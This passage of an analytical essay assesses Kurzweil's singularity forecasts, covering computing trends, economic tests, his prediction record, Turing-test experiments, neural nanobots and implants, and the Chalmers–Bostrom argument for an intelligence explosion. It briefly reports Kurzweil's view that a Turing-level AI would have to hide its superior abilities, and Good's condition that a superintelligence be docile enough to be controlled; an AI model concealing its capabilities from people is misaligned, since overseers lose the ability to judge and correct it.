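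In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before mid-century. At the sixteen-month pace, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy about 46,000 times the capacity of ten billion brains using his 2024 estimate of the brain's capacity, or 460 times using his 2005 estimate. Those are huge amounts of computation, but they give no reason to date the singularity to 2045 in particular.

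### S-curves and the limits of chips

Growth that has a ceiling often follows an S-curve, for which the usual formula is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Early on, an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. When a technology has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is hard to see in noisy data. At the halfway point it has fallen by half. A forecaster who fits an exponential to the early years can therefore match the data very closely and still be badly wrong about later years.

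Kurzweil agrees that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but he claims that the succession of technologies won't level off this century. Two critics, Jonathan Huebner and Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, have argued that innovation as a whole is already past its peak rate. The figures for computation per dollar up to 2023 don't support them. But Kurzweil is extrapolating from only four earlier transitions between technologies, and nobody can yet say what will replace the silicon chip.

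Kurzweil expected the successor to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack some parts of chips in layers, but much of the recent gain has come from processors that perform many simple calculations at once. In one updated version of his chart, the seven newest points are all Nvidia graphics processors. This is progress for AI because neural networks need that kind of arithmetic, but a program whose steps must follow one another gains much less. By 2015, Nordhaus had written that improvements in the speed of individual chips might have slowed for a decade, while parallel computing and better software made up the difference in many applications.

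The line on the chart therefore joins machines that do different kinds of work. Kurzweil made a similar switch in his 2001 projection. From 2000 onwards he counted the calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, and he acknowledged that this brought his dates forward by about six years. Such gains are hard to repeat. Chip designers can make arithmetic cheaper by storing numbers in fewer bits, going from 16 to eight to four, but they will soon run out of bits to remove. After that, the doubling will depend on cheaper transistors or a new technology, and shrinking transistors is now slower and more expensive than it used to be.

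Physical limits probably don't constrain the growth of computing power yet. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the energy needed for one computation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and a modern desktop. Kurzweil thinks the ultimate physical limits are a couple of centuries away. Even if he is right, he may be wrong about the pace of growth, which depends on whether engineers can find affordable ways to make the improvements that physics still allows.

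### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil applies his law beyond computers. In the 2001 essay he noted that the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web only a few. He concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

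This is much weaker evidence than the computing data, because the pattern depends on what he counts as a milestone. People know recent history in more detail than distant history, so the Web gets its own entry, while a billion years of bacterial evolution might get one or none. Such a list would appear to show acceleration even if important changes had come at a steady rate. Progress also has no unit that others could use to check the figure of 20,000 years.

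*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* also accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking the individual technologies he charts and leaving out the many that broke his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil does have a good example outside computing, since the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%. But his law gives no way to tell in advance which technologies will improve exponentially for decades.

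### From computation to intelligence

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not bring human-level AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their reasoning. AI also needs software, which developers could get only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

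They expected the reverse because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories must become, so progress slows. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because an engineer would also need to know how the parts work together.

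In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. His main reply was that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The genome contains far too little information to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. That is a fair point about the size of the design, but scientists may not be able to work the design out easily, because even a short design can be very hard to infer from the finished brain. An adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning that was never in the genome.

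The software came by the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, not from a theory of the brain or a scan of one. In 2012 an artificial neural network running on graphics processors won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers have trained ever larger networks since. A Cato Institute review credits the success of neural networks to cheap computing power and plentiful training examples.

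In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains why older methods had stalled. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed infections using hand-written rules, and in a 1979 comparison it did at least as well as doctors. But when programmers corrected one mistake in such a system, they often caused several others. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so 20 rules allow more than a million. Kurzweil calls this limit the "complexity ceiling", and it resembles Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake". Training a neural network avoids this limit because nobody has to write the rules. A computer adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its answers fit the examples, and with more computation it can do this for a larger network and more examples.

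This vindicates an important part of Kurzweil's argument. Cheap computation did produce general software, without a theory of intelligence or a map of the brain. He had also mentioned this route in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read and could then work through all the world's literature. Specialists often expected slower progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, estimated that a machine able to describe the content of a picture was at least two decades away, but Google presented one the next month. AI now outperforms experts in some fields, and Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 looks much weaker than it did in 2011.

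Kurzweil's comparison with the brain played little part in this success. Supercomputers passed his 2001 estimate of the brain's capacity around 2013, three years later than he had predicted, and nothing like human intelligence appeared then. Besides hardware, networks needed huge amounts of text and images made by people, and the supply of these doesn't double every sixteen months. New methods mattered too. Many of the later gains came from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models showed.

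The larger gap in the argument is that nobody knows how much an extra unit of computation adds to intelligence. If each doubling of computation improved ability by the same modest amount, exponential growth in computing would produce only steady growth in intelligence. Kurzweil writes of expanding human intelligence "millions-fold", but there is no scale on which one mind is a million times as intelligent as another. Like the hardware trend behind Vinge's forecast, his chart can indicate when computation will be affordable but not what it will be able to do.

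### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy. He argued that rapid progress in computing need not speed up economic growth, because people still need food and factories still need labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. If the elasticity between information and everything else is above one, people spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and the slowest-improving inputs limit growth.

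In one simulation he kept the amount of labour constant, made capital 10% more productive each year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth was unremarkable for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital eventually took almost all income, but wages were rising by 200% a year in year 80 because even a tiny share of such a large economy was worth a great deal.

Nordhaus drew seven tests from the model and applied them to American data. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has since adapted some of them in a regularly updated tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*.

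| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards fast-improving goods | No | Not included |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | No | Not included |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | No | Dropped as ambiguous |
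| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth accelerates | No | Not included |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. He extended the two positive trends and estimated that it was about a century or more away. In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), he again concluded that it was not near. These extrapolations have the opposite weakness to Kurzweil's. In Nordhaus's own simulation, the early decades look ordinary, so a straight line drawn through them would put the take-off much too late.

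The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of transformation among its twelve indicators. It rated two as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, including growth in output and in productivity among the neutral ones. The lab compares recent data with a trend held flat at its 2010 level, so an indicator can be rated strong just by continuing to rise at its old pace. Capital's share of income is one such indicator.

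Productivity growth may have started to rise, though it remains far below 20%. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, but he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent figures look less like those of the 1990s boom, when output itself accelerated, than those of 2009, when productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell.

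Kurzweil had expected to see the effects much earlier. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), his 2001 essay implied that the American economy would grow by at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, it grew that fast only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic.

Kurzweil answers that official statistics miss the value of free digital products, and he estimates that social media alone gives Americans more than $1 trillion of benefit a year. Nordhaus had considered the same objection and calculated that unmeasured internet use added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Kurzweil's estimate is much larger, at about 5% of the economy in 2019. If all this value had appeared since 2005, it would have raised annual growth by roughly a third of a percentage point, and growth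 would still have been below 3.5% in most years.

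## Kurzweil's dated predictions and the merging of brains with machines

Kurzweil bases his dates on the growth of computing power, but more computing power would not by itself bring about most of the events he predicts. They would also require medicines that slow ageing, robots small enough to travel through the brain, and a way for those robots to exchange signals with neurons.

### The timetable

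In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people chatting with it by text could not tell it from a human. In his 2024 book he keeps that date and predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of each mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 many millions of times.

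Kurzweil expects medical progress to keep older people alive long enough to benefit. He uses "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which it adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. According to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he told an audience in October 2025 that people would reach this point by roughly 2032, starting with those who look after their health most diligently. He also said that robots "the size of molecules" would enter the brain through its capillaries during the 2030s and connect it to the cloud.

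To his credit, Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date for a quarter of a century, but he has changed other parts of the timetable. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his book put escape velocity at 2030, two years earlier than his lecture did. The final gain in intelligence he predicts has also shrunk. In an older interview with WNYC Studios, he expected the intelligence of the whole "human/machine civilization" to grow a billionfold by 2045. He predicted a many millionfold gain on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* in 2022, and a millionfold gain at MIT. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him in January 2026 as saying that the next ten years would bring the singularity, which he defines as everyone being "at least a thousand times more intelligent".

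In Kurzweil's book, a thousandfold gain was only the milestone for the 2030s. The thousandfold and millionfold versions can be reconciled, since they are ten doublings apart, or about 13 years at his rate of one doubling every sixteen months. But if either gain counts as the singularity, the predicted date can vary by about a decade.

### His record

In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil says that he made 147 predictions in 1999 about the year 2009, and that 86% were correct within one year. He graded them himself in a 2010 report, which counted 127 as entirely or essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. Admirers now quote the figure as if it covered his whole career. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter by a business partner promoting a book and an event with him, has the figure in its headline.

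Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. He recruited volunteers from the discussion site Less Wrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers graded the statements through the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 forecasts with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments.

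| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Part of the difference arises because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the same book into predictions differently. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader can record one failure or four. Splitting statements can also help Kurzweil. One volunteer marked his forecast of intelligent roads for long-distance travel as false, but marked the next clause, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true.

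The rest of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' is mostly due to how strictly they judged the predictions. A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a technology common once people could buy it, even if few had. The volunteers may also have missed some recent products, or read vague sentences less charitably than Kurzweil did. Their figures are still the better guide, because people who spend their free time on a futurology forum are unlikely to be hostile to Kurzweil, and they had less reason than he did to want a high score. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, but still thought him an acceptable forecaster, because specific claims about the world ten years ahead are hard to get right.

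An accuracy percentage means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. The volunteers' top-rated forecast for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. A more impressive forecast, rated almost as highly, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move. All the graders agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. These concerned lifelike virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a fully convincing sense of touch.

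Another reader pointed out that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his software forecasts often came true, if late. TIME recalled in 2024 that he had expected speech-to-text to dominate writing by 2009. It didn't, but speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use within about another decade. Carbon nanotube chips, which he expected by 2019, were nowhere near the market. This pattern matters for his later dates because the 2029 prediction is mainly about software, whereas the merger depends on hardware and biology.

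### The Turing test and 2029

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a variation on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. A machine takes the man's place, and an interrogator asks questions by text. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the original game. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his figures of five-minute conversations and a 70% success rate for interrogators were a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the pass mark they are often mistaken for.

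UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-party version of the Turing test that the university's Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran with nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and after five minutes chose which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators chose it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they chose the real person. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

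Without the instructions about character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. Bergen explained that the models could appear human but were not as good at working out how. Other experiments have given mixed results, and those in which models passed were in English, with American participants and elaborate prompts. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) therefore repeated the test in Finland and in Finnish, which has relatively little training text, and a model passed there too.

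Kurzweil's own version is much harder. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The human candidates may not have neural implants or any other machine enhancement. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

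A judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new and see whether its personality stays consistent. Kurzweil told TWiT that a consistent personality was one of the things AI had not quite mastered. The short tests therefore do not settle the bet, but they fit his expectation that people will disagree for about five years about whether AI has passed, until everyone accepts by 2029 that it has.

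The experiments fit less well with what Kurzweil thought a pass would mean. He wrote that an AI at the level of the Turing test would far exceed the best humans in most fields and would have to hide it. GPT-4.5 passed the short test but was nowhere near that good. Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

AGI is now the more useful target. Kurzweil defines it strictly, as a system that can do what experts in every field can do, all at once. He also expects it to combine insights from different fields. By December 2026, AI exceeded experts in some fields but not all. He does not make clear whether "every field" includes surgery and plumbing, which would require capable robots as well as good software. If it covers only work done at a computer, 2029 is a reasonable date and may prove late.

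That is a remarkable change from 1999. By Kurzweil's account, several hundred experts at a Stanford conference around 2000 agreed that computers would eventually pass the test, but the consensus was that it would take a hundred years. His prediction will probably be much closer than theirs, even if it is off by several years.

### A year of life for every year

In 2024 Kurzweil told TIME that medical research was giving people back about four months for each year they aged. That figure would have to triple to reach twelve months by 2032.

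Death rates show how large a change that is. Among adults, the yearly risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age. Suppose medicine reduces the risk at every age by a fraction r each year. After t years, the risk for someone now aged x is

risk = a × 2^((x + t)/8) × (1 − r)^t

where a is a constant. Escape velocity means that this risk stops rising as the person gets older, which requires 1 − r = 2^(−1/8), or r ≈ 8.3%. In rich countries, death rates among older people have typically fallen by 1 or 2% a year. That is equivalent to getting back roughly one and a half to three months a year, somewhat less than Kurzweil's four. American life expectancy was about 79 years in 2014 and about 79 again in 2024, after a sharp fall and recovery during the pandemic.

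Kurzweil expects AI to break this pattern by replacing human medical trials with simulated ones. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but researchers would have to check any simulation of the body against real patients, and it takes years to learn whether a treatment makes people live longer. The 2032 date looks very unlikely, because cutting death rates by 8% a year from then would require a steady supply of treatments for heart disease, cancer, dementia and the other main causes of death, already in wide use.

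### What a nanobot would have to do

Kurzweil told TWiT that the merger would not require surgery. People would keep their biological brains but be unable to tell whether an idea came from the biological or the artificial part. A phone cannot make the two indistinguishable, however good its AI, because its owner still has to read or listen to the answer. Kurzweil's prediction therefore depends on devices that reach the brain through the blood and exchange signals directly with neurons.

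The first obstacle is size. A capillary is about five to ten thousandths of a millimetre wide, so narrow that red blood cells squeeze through in single file. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented some of the smallest programmable robots yet made. Each has a processor, sensors and solar cells, and can swim through liquid. It measures about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, so even its thinnest side is at least five times as wide as a capillary. Drug-carrying nanoparticles are small enough to pass, but they contain no computer, and a robot the size of a molecule would have no room for one.

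The device must then get past the blood–brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells that lines the brain's vessels and keeps most substances out. Doctors can open the barrier briefly with focused ultrasound, and some drugs cross it by attaching to molecules that the lining cells normally carry through. A nanobot might instead stay in the capillary, since most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one. It would have to detect the neurons' faint signals through the vessel wall without blocking blood flow.

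Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT came closest to Kurzweil's idea in November 2025. The researchers attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the intact blood-brain barrier to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons using power from near-infrared light shone from outside the head. The devices did not record from neurons or send data out, and the immune cells were drawn to inflammation, which a healthy brain would lack. The group hoped to begin clinical trials for treating disease within about three years.

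Power becomes a serious problem when the devices are numerous. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Nanobots the size of red blood cells, one for each neuron, would together fill less than a third of a teaspoon, so there is room for them. But the Pennsylvania and Michigan robot runs on about 75 billionths of a watt, and 16 billion devices using that much would give off

16 × 10⁹ × 75 × 10⁻⁹ W = 1,200 W

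The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, so this would fatally overheat it. One device per hundred neurons would use 12 watts, which is still a lot of extra heat. Engineers would have to cut the power by a factor of a hundred or more, while adding the ability to record, stimulate and transmit.

Communication is difficult for a similar reason. An antenna works poorly when it is far smaller than the wavelength it uses, so a cell-sized device cannot simply send radio signals to the cloud. One alternative is ultrasound, which researchers at Berkeley used in 2016 to record from nerves and muscles in rats. Their "neural dust" implants were a few millimetres long and reflected ultrasound back to a receiver. Nanobots would need relays near or inside the skull. If each of the 16 billion sent one bit per millisecond to indicate whether its neuron had fired, the relays would have to handle 16 trillion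 bits per second before compression.

Nobody has combined all these functions in one device of the right size, even in an animal. None of the functions breaks a law of physics, but Kurzweil's date leaves at most 13 years to invent the device, test it in animals and patients, and persuade regulators that healthy people should have billions of these devices in their heads.

### Implants that exist

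Surgeons already connect brains to computers with larger devices, called brain–computer interfaces. An electrode picks up electrical activity, and software learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move or speak. The main users are people with paralysis.

| Device | Position | Electrodes | People | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array (Blackrock Neurotech) | In the cortex | About 100 per array, often several arrays | Dozens since 2004 | 62 words a minute from attempted speech, in a 2023 Stanford study |
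| N1 (Neuralink) | In the cortex | 1,024 | 21 in trials by January 2026 | About 8 to 10 bits per second when moving a cursor |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | 10 in its first two trials | About 14 to 20 characters a minute, with help from eye tracking |
| Layer 7 (Precision Neuroscience) | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | Dozens, for short periods | Mainly recording; US clearance in 2025 for up to 30 days |

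The Stentrode has the most in common with Kurzweil's plan, because doctors insert it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. But from inside a vein, its electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, which limits users to simple commands such as clicks. An electrode generally has to be within about a tenth of a millimetre of individual neurons to separate their signals.

These speeds are life-changing for someone who can't move or speak, but they do not make anyone more intelligent. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 62 words a minute is about six bits per second, and a healthy person speaks more than twice as fast. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated that people rarely act on more than about ten bits per second whatever they are doing, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a faster connection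 will not help much, because the brain is the bottleneck. Kurzweil could answer that his nanobots would connect inside the cortex, before the bottleneck, where the brain handles far more information. But then the engineers would have to know what those internal signals mean.

Putting information into the brain is harder than getting it out. Stimulating the cortex can produce flashes of light or a feeling of touch, but nobody can write a memory, a skill or an argument into a brain. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, are the best evidence on Kurzweil's side. More than a million people have received them, and many learn to follow speech because the brain adapts to the crude signal. But the brain evolved to process sound, and it has no region for handling extra layers of cortex in a data centre.

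A merger would also need far more electrodes. Going from about 1,000 to one for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons takes 24 doublings. At the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's computing chart, that would take until about 2058. But the number of neurons that scientists could record at once doubled only about every seven years between the 1950s and 2011, a rate at which it would take well over a century. Neuralink is trying to go faster, and said in 2025 that it was aiming for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. A useful merger might need only a small fraction of the neurons, and injectable devices might scale quite differently from implants, but neither possibility supports a date in the 2030s.

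### Predictions within a lifetime

Kurzweil was 76 when his 2024 book came out. He would be 84 in 2032 and 97 in 2045. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that his first plan is to stay alive until longevity escape velocity, helped by about 80 pills a day, and that his fallback is to have his body frozen. Critics suspect that such forecasters choose dates early enough for the technology to save them.

The Maes–Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's own lifetime. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster would turn 70. The two roughly matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later extended this pattern to predictions about technology in general, though his evidence was anecdotal.

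Armstrong and Sotala tested the law in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which they took from a database of 257 statements about AI. They compared each date with the forecaster's expected lifespan. If the law held, the dates should have clustered near the end of that lifespan, but many fell well before or well after that point. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported a spreadsheet mistake in the paper, but it affected a different result, the comparison between experts and non-experts.

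The test is good evidence that the law does not hold for AI forecasts. It is weaker evidence against Maes's original observation, which was about mind uploading, because forecasters have much more to gain personally from uploading. Kurzweil fits her version badly, since he turned 70 in 2018, long before any of his dates. He fits the looser version only if escape velocity arrives in time, because few men live to 97. His hopes may have influenced his date for escape velocity, but the slow fall in death rates is a much better reason to doubt that date than his age.

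## The argument that self-improving AI would become superintelligent

Kurzweil bases his dates on trends that human engineers sustain, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion is about what would happen once AI did the engineering. If each AI system could build a better successor, and do so faster than the last, AI might soon go from about human level to far beyond it. The argument dates from the 1960s, but economists have only recently tried to measure whether the improvements would speed up or slow down.

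### Chalmers's three premises

Good thought that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

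1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timetable is far looser than Kurzweil's. Each premise also applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. The obstacles he had in mind were lack of interest, deliberate prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war. The slowdown that AI companies proposed in 2026 would be a mild case of deliberate prevention.

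Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, by 2040. The premise looks more plausible now than it did to him, since AI already exceeds experts in some fields. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, which let him set aside the objection that a machine might behave intelligently without having a mind.

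The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems are all built with machine learning. Someone could still reject the premise by claiming that human intelligence lies at a natural limit, but there is little reason to believe that.

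Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator. If it can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and every later system can do likewise, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creator. This assumes what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing other intelligent systems by the same proportion. He also explained how the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain from an endless series of machines is about 21%.

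Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, but Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing important. In the most thorough reply, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are fair, and Chalmers himself had named the thesis as the most promising place to attack his argument.

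### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the same process as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to achieve a given amount of improvement. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but the system can do more of it as it improves.

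If the system's own effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps at a modest rate. It grows faster than exponentially only if each improvement makes the next one easier. In Bostrom's main illustration, a system doubles in ability every 18 months while people apply a constant effort, so recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's ability. The system then starts to contribute as much effort as the people do. From that point, it doubles in ability in 7.5 months, becomes a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

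Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects the history behind it. Bostrom based the 18-month doubling roughly on Moore's law and advances in software, but chipmakers kept Moore's law going by greatly increasing their research, so research effort was not constant.

Bostrom also listed reasons why an AI near the human level might be easy to improve. It could absorb the contents of the Library of Congress or run on more hardware, or it might need only one more software insight to become superintelligent. Thorstad considers the first two plausible but limited, and the third a hope without evidence. Developers have since trained AI on far more text than any person could read, and it became much more capable without an intelligence explosion. That supports Thorstad on this point, although those systems contributed little to their own design until recently.

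### The growth equation

The simplest mathematical version of the argument is

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the system's intelligence, or an ability used as a proxy for it, c sets the initial pace, and k is how strongly intelligence contributes to its own growth. If effort is proportional to I, constant recalcitrance gives k = 1. Recalcitrance that falls as 1/I gives k = 2, and recalcitrance that rises with the square root of I gives k = 0.5.

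If I starts at 1, the solution is e^(ct) for k = 1, and for any other k it is

I(t) = [1 − (k − 1)ct]^(−1/(k − 1))

The table uses c = 0.5 a year.

| After | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 years | 11 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 12 | 148 | grows without bound |

The dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore about the value of k. The three curves are almost the same during the first year of self-improvement, so they will be hard to distinguish using early evidence. A value below one still allows a twelvefold gain in a decade, which could be enough for superintelligence on some scales. If k is above one, growth eventually becomes infinite, but not necessarily soon. It takes 1/((k − 1)c) years, which is ten years if k is 1.2 but 200 years if k is 1.01.

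No real quantity becomes infinite, so k must eventually fall. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 paper that fitted this kind of curve to the world's population and projected that it would be infinite by 2026. The curve had matched past data well, but people began to have fewer children, and the population is now a little over eight billion. An intelligence explosion requires k to stay above one for long enough to matter, and a good fit to past data can't establish that it will.

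### What I could stand for

Intelligence has no natural unit, so any value of k is meaningless until someone specifies what I measures. Chalmers noticed this problem. If successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale, their scores on a logarithmic scale are only 1, 2 and 3, so the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on the other.

Chalmers suggested that the argument does not need to measure intelligence on one scale. It needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes, the linked abilities explode too. Such links are not guaranteed. Chalmers thought the link was plausible for doing science and less so for being happy.

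Economists mostly use algorithmic efficiency as their measure, which is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It has a clear unit and has improved quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency gains can also speed up further research. If AI systems do the research and an improvement halves the computation each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them.

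The standard model for this comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the equation reduces to the simple one with k = 1 + λ − β. So k is above one exactly when the ratio λ/β, usually written r, is above one. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above one, each round of research raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the effort the next round needs.

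### The burden of proof

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects the further claim that self-improvement would then increase its intelligence at an accelerating rate, until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible is not enough.

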